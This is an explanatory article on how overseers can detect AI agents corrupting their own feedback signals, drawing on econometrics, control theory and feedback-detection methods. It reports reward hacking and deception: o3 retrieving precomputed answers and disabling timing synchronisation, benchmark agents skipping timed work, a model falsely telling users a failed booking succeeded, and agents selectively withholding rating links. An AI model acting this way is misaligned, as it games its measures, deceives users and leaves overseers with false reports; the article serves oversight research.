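# How to tell when an AI agent's own actions have corrupted the signals it steers by

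## How a signal comes to depend on the agent that reads it

An AI agent is a program that chooses a series of actions, usually guided by a number that shows how well its previous actions went. A trading program uses prices, a coding agent uses test results, and a customer-support agent uses ratings. The agent's own actions can change these numbers, so when it adjusts its behaviour to them, it may end up reacting to changes it caused. Economists and statisticians worked on ways to detect this long before there were AI agents to apply them to.

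*The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes an autonomous penetration-testing scanner, which attacks a web application with the owner's permission to find its weak points. The scanner has a fixed budget of actions and must decide at each step which tool to run against which address. It also has a rate limiter, which holds requests back when traffic is heavy and answers in the server's place with a synthetic "503", the standard web code for an unavailable service. At the point where the scanner computes its reward, this answer looks the same as an application failure. A scheduler that learns from reward therefore learns to avoid parts of the application that never failed, in Moutesidis's words "because the agent protected them".

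How often this happened is unclear. The intended design flags throttled answers so that the scheduler can ignore them, but the test software for the main experiments did not pass the flag on. Its exported data contain no throttle events, either because none occurred or because none were recorded. The same scanner also let some tools record an empty address, so the check for repeated work failed and every re-run earned a reward for novelty. Two configurations each ran a single tool over and over into errors, which was useless, but the one whose tool recorded an empty address scored +44.4 and the other scored −8.1. The learning schedulers had already trained on these scores, so Moutesidis had to rerun the whole comparison.

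The *signal* is the quantity the agent observes and adjusts its behaviour to, here the reward computed from response codes. The *target* is what the signal should measure, here the condition of the application under test. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it turns observations into actions, and its *overseer* is the person, team or system responsible for it, often with access the agent lacks. A signal is *endogenous* if its value depends causally on the agent's own earlier actions, and *exogenous* if it does not. A signal is *corrupted* if the agent's actions change it without a matching change in the target. The scanner's error codes are endogenous because the pace of its requests sets off the limiter, and corrupted because they got worse while the application stayed the same.

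A signal can be endogenous and still work properly. A thermostat whose reading never responded to the heating would be broken, and engineers build such loops on purpose. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) remark in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that dynamical systems theory, unlike machine learning, does not always treat feedback as undesirable. But if the heater is directly under the thermometer, the reading climbs and the thermostat switches off while the far end of the room is still cold. The signal responds to the agent in both setups, so a test for responsiveness alone would not tell them apart.

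### Four routes

Pagan and colleagues sorted the feedback loops in automated decision systems by the part of the system that a decision feeds back into. They had lending, hiring and recommendation in mind. Their scheme also applies to agents, with some regrouping and one addition for agents that keep notes.

An agent affects its signal most directly when its actions change the target, the outcome it is trying to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that an applicant will probably default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the larger payments push the borrower into default. The repayment record is accurate, so on the definition above it is endogenous but not corrupted. The bank would be wrong, however, to take the default as proof that its model had judged the applicant correctly.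 The change in the target can also last, as when a news recommender shifts its readers' political opinions by choosing what they read.

An action can also change the measurement without changing the target. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a clear example. It asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and scored the result on speed and on agreement with a known correct answer. The program o3 wrote searched the running test for the answer that the scoring code had already computed, and returned that. It also switched off the synchronisation that makes the clock wait for the processor to finish. The measured time fell almost to zero, though no calculation became faster. Agents tested in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of task, produced similar programs. One did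 its computation on the first pass, which satisfied the correctness check, and then did no work in the timed repeats.

A signal can come to depend on the agent that reads it without anyone cheating. The time a person spends looking at an item depends on what the recommender displays, as Pagan and colleagues point out, so viewing time can change with the display even when the person's interests stay the same.

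In a third route, each measurement is sound, but the agent's actions change who or what gets measured. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) had language models play a customer-service agent instructed to share a rating link at the end of each conversation. Some of the simulated customers were friendly and satisfied, and others were belligerent. The researchers measured how much more often a model left out the link with the belligerent ones. An agent that does this collects sincere ratings, but their average describes only the customers it chose to ask. The same selection can happen without the agent choosing whom to measure. Voice assistants have worked less well for non-native speakers, and Pagan and colleagues describe how such users may give up on the product, after which its data come only from people whose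 speech it recognizes. This is harder to catch than a disabled clock because an auditor would find no false entries.

Agents with a memory add a last route, because they write records that they later read. As Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) put it in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, the agent's output becomes its input. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a service agent over 100 rounds, with a memory of past cases and the feedback each had earned. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with high ratings, and its conduct on a set of ten test requests, steady until then, abruptly became worse. This result comes from one model in one simulation, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how common it is. Chance events can also affect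 later behavior through memory. In a much larger experiment, described in *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) had a model write a lesson after a reliable tool had failed once by accident. Fresh sessions given that lesson picked the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for sessions given an irrelevant note instead.

### A support agent that steers by ratings

The detection methods are easier to compare on a single example, and customer ratings are a good one because an experiment has shown that training on user feedback can corrupt it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the failure. Users tended to give bad feedback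 when the model admitted the error. During training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which improved its feedback even though the user still had no ticket.

Suppose, then, that a support agent looks at its average rating and adjusts how hard it presses customers for a good one. Two equations describe the situation:

S = V + bA

A = −kS + u

S is the rating and V is real customer satisfaction. A is how hard the agent presses, for instance by flattering the customer or pleading for five stars, and b is the number of rating points that one unit of pressing adds. The second equation is the agent's policy. The positive number k measures how strongly the agent reacts to its ratings, and the minus sign means it presses harder when they fall. The term u is the part of its pressing that does not depend on ratings, such as a new greeting template or random variation in its wording.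 S, V, A and u are deviations from their means, so zero stands for an ordinary week. V and u are independent, each with variance 1.

Pressing appears in the equation for the rating but has no effect on V, because the example assumes that pressing makes nobody happier. Pressing therefore belongs to the route where only the measurement changes. If b is not zero, the rating is corrupted.

Each equation contains the other's left-hand side. Substituting one into the other removes the circle:

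S = (V + bu) / (1 + bk)

A = (u − kV) / (1 + bk)

If b = 0.5 and k = 1, and satisfaction drops by one unit in a week when u is zero, the rating drops by only 0.67, because the agent presses 0.67 units harder and adds back 0.33 points. An overseer who looks at the rating sees two thirds of the drop. This would be tolerable if u were always zero. The rating would be a scaled-down version of satisfaction, so good weeks would still rank above bad ones, and anyone who knew b and k could multiply by 1.5 to recover V exactly. When u varies, no rescaling can recover V, because the rating also moves for reasons that have nothing to do with customers.

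The model is crude. Real agents react with a delay, and pestering customers probably makes them less satisfied, so A would lower V a little. But the model does capture the overseer's problem, which is that they can see S and usually log A, while V, u, b and k are hidden.

### Related ideas, and three questions

Several fields have names for parts of this. *Performative prediction* is prediction that changes the outcomes or the data it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give one example that fulfils itself and one that defeats itself: a platform that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently and so gets the click, while a traffic service that forecasts an empty road fills it with cars. Formally, a model with parameters θ meets data from a distribution D(θ) that depends on those parameters, where ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed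 D. If φ is the model now in use, the expected loss of its replacement θ splits into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the loss on the current data, and reducing it is learning. The part in brackets is the change in loss that comes from changing the data, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing it "steering".

*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike coined the term in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They stress that such shifts are not bad in themselves. For example, when a collision alarm works well, the collisions it warns of don't happen. The term *reward hacking*, or specification gaming, does imply that something has gone wrong. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action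 as a hack if it scores highly but developers or users did not intend it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts its collection of firsthand cases by whether the fault lay in the reward itself or in a constraint that the designers wrongly thought would hold. Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a goal, is an older and vaguer related idea.

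*Reflexivity*, a central idea in the investor George Soros's account of financial markets, is the two-way connection between what people believe about a situation and what they do to it. The situation shapes their beliefs as they try to understand it, and those beliefs shape the situation when they act. When both happen at once, neither the situation nor the beliefs can serve as an independent variable. Soros does not claim to have discovered reflexivity. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, Soros (2014) credits earlier writers, including the economist John Maynard Keynes and the sociologist Robert Merton, with recognising at least parts of the idea, often under other names.

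These terms overlap but differ in scope. Performative prediction concerns forecasts and the outcomes they bring about, whereas auto-induced shift covers anything an algorithm does to its own inputs, including driving some users away. Neither term addresses whether the data still measure what they should. Reward hacking requires that the agent gain on its score. The throttled scanner did not, so it is a case of auto-induced shift but not of reward hacking. Soros restricts reflexivity to situations with thinking participants, which excludes the thermostat. His point about the missing independent variable still describes the ratings example well up to a point, since S depends on A and A depends on S. But V and u come from outside this loop, and a method with access to such an outside source of variation can use it to begin to separate the two dependencies.

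Much confusion comes from treating three questions as one, though they need different evidence. The first is whether the signal responds to the agent at all. In the example, it does if b differs from zero, meaning that the same customers in the same week would have given different ratings had the agent pressed less.

Another question is whether the signal still measures the target. A signal that responds to the agent's actions may or may not do so, as the two heaters show. Even without such a response, a signal can stop measuring its target for reasons unrelated to the agent, as when a website redesigns its rating form and the ratings no longer reflect satisfaction. Answering this question requires some knowledge of V that does not come from S.

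The next question is whether the agent exploits the gap between signal and target. Krueger and colleagues, who also built small tests for this, distinguish three conditions. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance, *revealed* to a learner that would come to act on it given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* by a learner that does act on it. In the ratings example, the incentive to press is present whenever b is positive. An agent whose pressing all came from u would still collect the extra points, but by accident. It would differ from an agent that pursues the incentive in what it would do if pressing stopped working. The repair also depends on whether the agent is exploiting the gap. The scanner needs only a correct label on its throttled responses, and after that it has no reason to misbehave. METR warns that if an agent has learned to pursue high scores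 by any available means, penalising the hacks that a monitor catches may simply teach it subtler ones.

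## Why watching the agent at work does not settle the question

The overseer of the support agent has a log of how hard the agent pressed each week and what rating it received. Plotting one against the other and fitting a line can give the wrong answer about whether pressing moves the rating, for reasons economists who study markets have long known.

Suppose a researcher records the price of bread and the quantity sold every week to learn how much less people buy when the price rises. Each data point is where that week's demand curve crosses that week's supply curve. If only the harvest varies, supply shifts along a fixed demand curve and the points trace out demand. If only people's appetite varies, the points trace out supply. Price and quantity then rise together, and she might conclude that people buy more bread because it costs more. Usually both vary, and the fitted line matches neither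 curve. Economists call this problem *simultaneity*. When two quantities determine each other at the same time, a regression of one on the other mixes the two directions of influence.

The ratings example also has two lines, S = V + bA for the effect of pressing and A = −kS + u for the agent's policy. The slope from an ordinary regression of S on A is their covariance divided by the variance of A. With V and u independent and each of variance 1, the solved equations give

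Cov(S, A) = (b − k) / (1 + bk)²

Var(A) = (1 + k²) / (1 + bk)²

slope = (b − k) / (1 + k²)

For b = 0.5 and k = 1, the slope is −0.25. A unit of pressing raises the rating by half a point but appears in the log to lower it by a quarter of a point, because the agent presses hardest in bad weeks. With two years of weekly records, the standard error would be about 0.07, so the wrong answer would be statistically significant, and more data would only make the overseer more confident in it.

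If u has variance σ² instead of 1, the slope is a weighted average of two numbers:

slope = w·b + (1 − w)·(−1/k), where w = σ² / (σ² + k²)

One of them is the true effect, b. The other, −1/k, comes from solving the agent's policy for S. When the agent acts with no randomness, w is zero and A = −kS, so every point falls exactly on the line S = −A/k. That line would be the same whether pressing added five points or none, so the perfect fit gives no information about b.

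A better statistical method applied to the same log would not help, because the causal effect is not *identified*, meaning that the available kind of data could not determine it, however much there was. The overseer does not know the variances of V and u, so the two worlds below are both possible.

| | Pressing works | Pressing does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of pressing, b | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent's reaction, k | 1 | 0.4 |
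| Variance of satisfaction, V | 1 | 0.56 |
| Variance of u | 1 | 0.80 |
| Variance of ratings, S | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Variance of pressing, A | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Covariance of S and A | −0.22 | −0.22 |

The rating is corrupted in one world and sound in the other, but the overseer can observe only the last three rows, which are the same in both worlds. If V and u follow normal distributions and the weeks are independent, every other statistic of the log is the same too.

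### The thermostat problem

An agent that controls its signal well tends to produce a slope of zero. This can mislead an overseer more easily than a slope with the wrong sign, which might at least raise suspicion.

In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good one. Between 1988 and 1997, the velocity of money, the rate at which it changes hands, was rising, and the Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2% a year. Velocity then fell, and the Fed let money grow by 7.5% a year. Inflation stayed low throughout because the Fed adjusted money growth to offset the changes in velocity. Someone who had only the figures for money and prices might wrongly conclude that money has no effect on prices.

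Friedman was praising the Fed, and it was the economist Nick Rowe who drew the statistical lesson. His example, quoted in Washington Monthly, is a driver on a hilly road. If the driver adjusts the gas pedal correctly, speed correlates with neither the pedal nor the hills.

The point is much older than either of them. In *Some Implications of Endogenous Stabilization Policy*, Goldfeld and Blinder (1972) traced it to work by John Kareken and Robert Solow in 1963 and calculated how large the error could be. They were criticizing a method associated with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which regressed national income on measures of government spending and money and took the coefficients as the effects of policy. Suppose a government forecasts the next shock to income and sets its spending to cancel it. Let r be the correlation between forecast and shock. If no other authority is successfully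 doing the same, Goldfeld and Blinder's formulas imply that the regression gives the true effect multiplied by 1 − r². A mediocre forecaster (r = 0.5) therefore appears to have three quarters of its real influence, a very good one (r = 0.95) about a tenth, and a perfect one none.

When a central bank is also steering the economy and the two make similar forecasting errors, the estimated effect can have the wrong sign. In one case Goldfeld and Blinder tabulated, the estimate was −0.16 times the true effect. The St. Louis economists had reported effects of about 5.5 for money and 0.05 for government purchases. Goldfeld and Blinder showed that true values of about 5.25 and 2 could have produced those figures, though other explanations were possible. They wrote that such coefficients "hopelessly entangle" the skill of the authorities with the strength of their tools.

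Suppose the support agent can read the tone of its conversations and so predict a bad week before the ratings arrive. It presses just enough to cancel the damage, which with b = 0.5 means two units of pressing for every unit of lost satisfaction. The rating then reflects only what the agent failed to foresee, and it is uncorrelated with both pressing and satisfaction. An overseer who took the lack of correlation between pressing and rating as evidence that the agent was not influencing its rating would clear the agent even though the rating no longer tracks satisfaction.

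### Does the order of events help?

The problem arises partly because S and A are determined in the same week. If the agent instead bases this week's pressing on last week's rating, this week's satisfaction cannot affect the pressing, and the regression can give the right answer. Goldfeld and Blinder prove this for several kinds of policy that respond only to past data, or to expected values that carry no information about the current shock.

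The exception often fails because satisfaction usually carries over from one week to the next. If its correlation between neighbouring weeks is 0.8 and the other numbers stay the same, the slope is 0.2 instead of 0.5. A policy can also react between one recorded figure and the next. Goldfeld and Blinder note that the Federal Reserve can change policy within a quarter, while the economists studying it use quarterly figures. Kareken and William Poole, who commented on their paper, expected the bias to be small in practice, since policy makers can hardly respond to a quarter they cannot yet observe. This is less reassuring for software, because an agent can change its tone mid-conversation while its overseer looks at weekly averages.

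A *Granger causality test* relies on the order of events more directly. It checks whether past actions improve a forecast of the signal beyond what the signal's own past provides. If the agent follows a fixed rule, the test can miss a real effect. For example, if pressing always equals −k times the previous week's rating, the record of pressing is the record of past ratings multiplied by a constant. Adding it doesn't improve the forecast, so the test finds no effect even if b is large. The thermostat problem produces the same result for a different reason, because an agent that cancels every foreseeable change in the signal leaves no change for its actions to predict.

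The test can also find an effect where none exists. If an agent reads complaints on Monday and presses harder on Tuesday, the pressing will appear to cause the bad ratings that customers post on Friday, even if it has no effect. This happens because the pressing comes before the ratings and predicts them.

Economists have argued over this for decades when studying money and output. *Why We Don't Know Whether Money Causes Output* (Carlstrom and Gamber, 1989) calls the evidence weak and sometimes contradictory. The chapter *Money-Income Causality* discusses a radical view that money merely follows the economy and has no real effects. Support for this view came mainly from vector autoregressions, which regress each of several series on the past values of all of them and are often used for Granger tests. The chapter reports that the view won few converts and notes that the Federal Reserve examines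 business conditions before it decides policy. An overseer has reason to investigate further if a Granger test is positive, and little reason to stop if it is negative.

Most machine-learning teams would try *drift detectors* first. These compare recent data with earlier data and raise an alarm when the joint distribution P(X, Y) has changed, whatever the cause. A half-point rise in the average rating sets off the same alarm whether customers have become happier or the agent has pressed one unit harder. An agent that has pressed equally hard since its first day sets off no alarm, because there is no cleaner period to compare with.

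*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) starts from this limitation. The researchers distinguish drift caused by a model's own predictions from *intrinsic* drift, which has other sources, and they could separate the two only by interfering with the predictions. Their method, CheckerBoard, replaces the model's predictions for some or all cases with a fixed alternating pattern of labels and swaps the labels at set intervals. It then tests whether cases become more common where the pattern assigns the label suspected of attracting them. In simulations, it usually detected the model's influence when that influence was strong or the intervals were long. False alarms occurred in 0% to 20% of runs, which the researchers regard as low, though they had set the significance threshold at 1%. Intrinsic drift could also hide the model's effect.

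### What control engineers know about loops

Engineers face the same problem when they model a machine that is already running under automatic control. They often cannot switch the controller off, because the process would become unsafe or production would stop. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) surveys what engineers can learn with the controller on, and *Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) returns to the subject.

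The first example in the survey will look familiar. An engineer who applies standard correlation or spectral analysis to the input and output of a simple loop gets the inverse of the controller, which is the −1/k of the ratings example. A second example is more troubling because it defeats a better method too. Let the output y persist from one moment to the next with strength p, and let b again be the effect of the action u:

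y(t) = p·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + e(t)

The controller sets u(t) = g·y(t), where g is its *gain*, and e is random noise. Substituting one into the other gives

y(t) = (p + bg)·y(t−1) + e(t)

The data determine only the sum p + bg. If we add any amount to b and subtract g times that amount from p, the result fits the record equally well. Knowing g exactly does not help. Even an overseer with the agent's full source code could be unable to determine p and b separately.

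Changing the gain g does help. Suppose the sum is 0.3 when the gain is −1, and 0.6 after someone resets the gain to −0.4. The sum has risen by 0.3 and the gain by 0.6, so b must be 0.5 and p must be 0.8. More generally, Gustavsson and colleagues prove that two suitably different controllers are enough for a process with one input and one output, provided there is a delay somewhere in the loop. Adding a sufficiently varied outside signal to the controller's commands also works. If p is known from another source, one controller is enough.

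Changing the agent's policy would also distinguish the two worlds in the table. If the overseer doubles the agent's reaction to its ratings, their variance falls from 0.56 to 0.31 in the world where pressing works and stays at 0.56 in the other. This assumes that customers keep behaving as before, which they may not once they notice that the agent has changed.

Feedback is therefore less of an obstacle than a lack of outside variation. In some simple cases that Gustavsson and colleagues analysed, experiments with feedback were at least as accurate as experiments without it when both had to keep the output equally steady. The choice of method still matters. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) gives students 10,000 measurements from a system under feedback. Spectral analysis produces a peak that the real system does not have, with a narrow uncertainty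 band around it. A model that has the correct structure for the process but leaves out the noise is also far off. Modelling the noise properly brings the estimate very close to the truth.

No one can tell from the finished record alone whether it was informative enough. Gustavsson and colleagues show how to construct, for a fixed, noise-free linear controller, a different process that would have left the same record. A complex enough controller can sometimes rule out such alternatives without any outside signal, but the engineer can confirm this only by already knowing how complex the process is.

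### When the log is enough

The log can still be enough if the agent sometimes acts differently in the same circumstances. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when this is so for predictions that influence their own outcomes, such as a credit score that determines an applicant's interest rate. They want to know

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

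which is the average outcome Y for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to a prediction that merely happened to be ŷ. For the support agent, x is everything it can see about a customer, ŷ is how hard it presses, and Y is the rating.

Most predictors are deterministic, meaning the same features x always give the same prediction, ŷ = f(x). The log therefore contains only one value of ŷ for each x, and no record of what would have happened under another. If the outcome depends on both features and prediction through a function M(x, ŷ), then h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)) fits the log just as well, even though it depends only on the features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that the effect of a deterministic predictor is not identifiable without further assumptions.

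The researchers also show that careless use of the log can do harm. They took census data on income, made predictions affect the outcomes by a known amount, and trained a second model to forecast outcomes, with the first model's predictions among its inputs. Because the first model was deterministic and linear, the second could not separate the effect of the features from that of the predictions, and it attributed the whole outcome to the predictions. When the researchers replaced the first model, the second model's forecasts were worse than those of a model trained without the predictions.

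Randomness in the old predictor removes the difficulty, but only for the range of predictions it covered. The condition, called *output overlap*, is that for every x, any range of predictions that the new predictor might produce must be one that the old predictor also produced with positive probability for that same x. A log from an agent that sometimes pressed a little more or less than usual can therefore support conclusions about slightly pushier agents, but not about one that begs. The randomness with which language models usually choose their words does not by itself satisfy the condition, because an agent can phrase the same plea for five stars in a hundred ways without changing how hard it presses.

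Without randomisation, the effect of a prediction can still be estimated by making assumptions about its form. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues offer two ways to do this, both of which require the features X and the prediction Ŷ to contribute separately to the outcome, so that Y = g₁(X) + g₂(Ŷ) plus noise. The first requires the predictor to be more complex than the direct influence of the features. Suppose the direct influence of x on outcomes is linear, while the predictor also uses x². Any dependence of the outcomes on x² must then come through the prediction, and its size can be used to calculate the effect. The second uses predictions that jump. If the agent asks for five stars only when its estimate of a customer's mood falls below some cutoff, customers just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so a sudden step in their ratings is the effect of asking. Without the assumption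 of separate contributions, the step measures the effect only for customers near the cutoff.

In the simulations, random noise, a more complex predictor and rounded predictions each let the second model forecast outcomes under a new predictor about as well as if it had trained on those outcomes. Even a little noise was enough, given 200,000 records. But the researchers had built the effect into the simulated data in a form that met their assumptions. An overseer has to justify those assumptions from knowledge of the system, because the alternatives fit a deterministic log equally well.

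The results also rest on the assumptions that predictions do not change who turns up and that one person's prediction does not affect another's outcome. A support agent could easily violate both, because customers it pesters may stop writing in and may warn their friends.

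## Adding small random changes and watching for an echo

Logs of an agent's ordinary behaviour often lack outside variation, but an overseer who can interfere with the agent can supply it. The simplest way is to add small random numbers to the agent's actions, record them, and check later whether the signal moved with them. The random numbers can affect the signal only through the agent's actions, so a correlation stronger than chance would explain shows that the signal responds to the agent.

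*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) turned this idea into a method for a classifier at Google. In their reply to the paper's NeurIPS reviews, the researchers explained why the company needed one. The search-advertising team had a model that judged whether a query and an advertisement had a property the researchers call "shoppiness". Other teams wanted to use its output, for instance to show a seller's rating beside shoppy ads. If the rating attracted clicks, and the model used click rates as an input, those ads would look even shoppier to it. The team could not simply check the model's accuracy, because people had labelled examples only once, before launch. Worry about such loops had already delayed some projects.

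### Noise in a live predictor

Let ŷ₁ be the model's prediction for one case today and ŷ₂ its prediction for the same case tomorrow. Write ŷ₂[y] for what tomorrow's prediction would be if the system published y today, and ŷ₂[∅] for what it would be if the system published nothing. Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference:

feedback = ŷ₂[ŷ₁] − ŷ₂[∅]

Statisticians call the two terms *potential outcomes*, because each belongs to a different course of action and only one can be taken. Switching the model off for some cases would reveal the second term, but in a large software system it may be unclear what the other programs should do without a prediction. The researchers therefore leave the model on and publish ŷ₁ + ν, where ν is a random number with mean zero, drawn separately for each case.

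They also assume that feedback is additive, so that ŷ₂[y] = ŷ₂[∅] + f(y) for some function f. In the simplest version f(y) = βy, and raising today's prediction by one unit raises tomorrow's by β. A regression of tomorrow's predictions on today's would not give β, since an ad that looks shoppy today will usually look shoppy tomorrow with or without feedback. A regression on the noise alone does:

β̂ = Cov(ŷ₂, ν) / Var(ν)

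With n independent cases, the variance of this estimate is approximately

Var(β̂) ≈ Var(ŷ₂) / (n · Var(ν))

where Var(ŷ₂) is the variance that tomorrow's predictions would have without the added noise. The estimate improves with more cases or larger noise, and gets worse when the predictions vary a lot for other reasons.

Much of that other variation is predictable, and the method can remove it. Let μ(y) be the average of tomorrow's predictions among cases whose prediction today is y. Subtracting μ(ŷ₁) from ŷ₂ before the regression leaves only the part that today's prediction does not explain, and the variance in the formula shrinks by exactly the variance of μ(ŷ₁). Suppose tomorrow's predictions have a standard deviation of 2, and today's account for three quarters of their variance. The residual standard deviation is then 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 50,000 cases, the standard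 error is

1 / (0.1 × √50,000) ≈ 0.045

Without the subtraction it would be 0.089, and the overseer would need four times as many cases to make up the difference.

A standard error of 0.045 gives an 80% chance of detecting a β of about 0.125 at the usual 5% significance level. If β were 0.05, the test would miss it about four times in five. Doubling the noise helps as much as quadrupling the number of cases, so the choice depends on how much disturbance the system can tolerate. If the harm depends only on the largest change, Wager and colleagues suggest adding or subtracting a fixed amount at random, which gives the most variance for a given maximum change.

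Feedback is often not a straight line. If seller ratings appear only on ads that score above some cutoff, f has a jump there. The general method has three steps:

1. Publish ŷ₁ + ν, and record ŷ₁, ν and the next prediction ŷ₂.
2. Fit a smooth curve μ that predicts ŷ₂ from ŷ₁.
3. Regress ŷ₂ − μ(ŷ₁) on f(ŷ₁ + ν) − E[f(ŷ₁ + ν) | ŷ₁], building f from a set of curves chosen in advance.

The left side of the last regression measures how far a case's outcome was from the usual outcome for such cases. The right side measures how much feedback its draw of noise produced, compared with an average draw. Each case gives information only about the slope of f near its own prediction, and the additive assumption lets the researchers join these local pieces into one curve.

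The height of the curve is unknown, because adding a constant to f changes neither side. Wager and colleagues "rather arbitrarily" set the average feedback to zero. If publishing a prediction raised every later prediction by the same amount, whatever its value, that would count as feedback under their definition, but their method would not detect it.

The pilot study tested the method on artificial feedback, which the researchers added to historical logs from a classifier in use at the search engine. It is therefore not evidence of feedback in the live system. Half a dozen rules raised an input by a random amount when that input was already high and the prediction was positive. The researchers used half of the roughly 100,000 data points to fit the classifier and the other half to simulate feedback over five periods, with noise of 0.1 on the classifier's log-odds scale. The method recovered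 the shape of the feedback, though not perfectly. The test was hard in that the rules did not fit the additive assumption, but it was made easier because the researchers expected a jump at zero and built one into their curves.

One reviewer complained that the paper gave the size of the added noise but not of the natural noise, so readers could not tell whether 0.1 was a large disturbance. The researchers answered that the company would not let them describe the system further because the details could help spammers. The pilot is therefore reasonable evidence that the calculation works on realistic data, but it does not show how often deployed models have feedback or how much noise an overseer would need to find it.

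### When predictions change who turns up

Wager and colleagues follow the same case from one period to the next, so their method may miss changes in which cases arrive. For example, if a lender approves a certain kind of applicant and more of that kind then apply, the predictions for existing applicants may not change. CheckerBoard, a detector by Gower-Winter and colleagues, is designed to detect this kind of change by replacing a model's predictions with an alternating pattern.

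In the basic set-up, each case has one feature between −1 and 1, the pattern divides the cases at zero, and the labels swap every 1,000 cases, for 100,000 cases in total. The method measures how the density of cases changes between the first 100 and the last 100 cases of each 1,000-case trial, separately for cases the pattern labelled correctly and incorrectly. A Mann-Whitney test then ranks all the changes together and checks whether one group tends to grow more than the other. Because the labels swap, an unrelated trend will usually favour both groups about equally over many trials. A cluster of cases that drifts across the boundary by chance within a trial can still mislead the test.

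CheckerBoard raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. At a threshold of 1%, fifty runs without feedback should produce an alarm in about one run at most, even with a separate test for each class, but in some settings the method raised alarms in five. An overseer should therefore not rely on the nominal threshold, and should first run the detector on simulated data without feedback to measure its false alarm rate.

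The method also works less well when it has to share cases with the model it is meant to check. Gower-Winter and colleagues paired CheckerBoard with a simple model that predicts class 1 whenever the feature is above zero. When CheckerBoard labelled every case, it detected strong feedback in all runs. Detection fell to 58% when the model labelled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when it labelled half. This happened partly because fewer cases followed the CheckerBoard pattern, and partly because the model had already reshaped the population until it stopped changing, which left no drift to detect. When the other model predicted at random, and so attracted nobody in particular, it could take up to 75% of the cases before detection suffered much. Such a test is therefore best run early, before the agent's influence has settled.

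An ordinary drift detector called ADWIN, paired with the same simple model, outperformed CheckerBoard at all but the weakest level of feedback, though it cannot identify what caused the drift. Another detector, DDM, missed the feedback because it detects rising error rates, and here the feedback made the model more accurate by bringing in more of the cases that the model got right. An overseer who monitors only accuracy could mistake this for an improvement.

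All these results come from simulated feedback, some of it added to real datasets. CheckerBoard did very well on loan and drinking water data but failed completely on credit card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent.

### Random predictions before deployment

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, run the experiment before there is a model to deploy. While collecting training data, they give each case a prediction by coin flip, let people act on it, and wait for the outcome. They then use a chi-squared test to compare how often the outcome occurred among the cases given each prediction. They call this procedure OPAB, for outcome performativity A/B detection. A good loan officer's predictions would not work in place of the coin flip, because the two groups would repay at different rates even if the predictions had no effect.

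Let α₀ be the probability of the outcome when the prediction is 0, and α₁ the probability when it is 1. Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where 3.841 is the value the chi-squared statistic must exceed for significance at the 5% level. If a prediction raises the probability of an outcome from 0.50 to 0.55, then

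N = 3.841 × 0.9975 / 0.005 ≈ 766

They present this as the minimum for reliable detection, but with 766 cases per group, an overseer would have only a roughly 50% chance of detecting the effect. In their proof, they put the average result of the experiment into the test and solve for the N at which the statistic equals 3.841, but about half of actual results fall below the average. An 80% chance requires replacing 3.841 with (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, which raises N to about 1,570. A 90% chance requires about 2,100.

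Rare outcomes require far more cases. Raising a probability from 1.0% to 1.1% is also an increase of one tenth, but the same formula gives about 80,000 cases per group, again for only an even chance of detecting the increase.

For any given number of cases, some effects are too small to find. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the settings in which N exceeds the available number *regions of indistinguishability*. With 1,000 cases per group and outcomes that occur about half the time, differences below about 4.4 percentage points fall in this region under their formula. For an 80% chance of detection, the difference must be at least about 6.3 points. An overseer who finds nothing with 1,000 cases per group has therefore not ruled out an effect of five points, which could matter a great deal to an agent that benefits from it every day.

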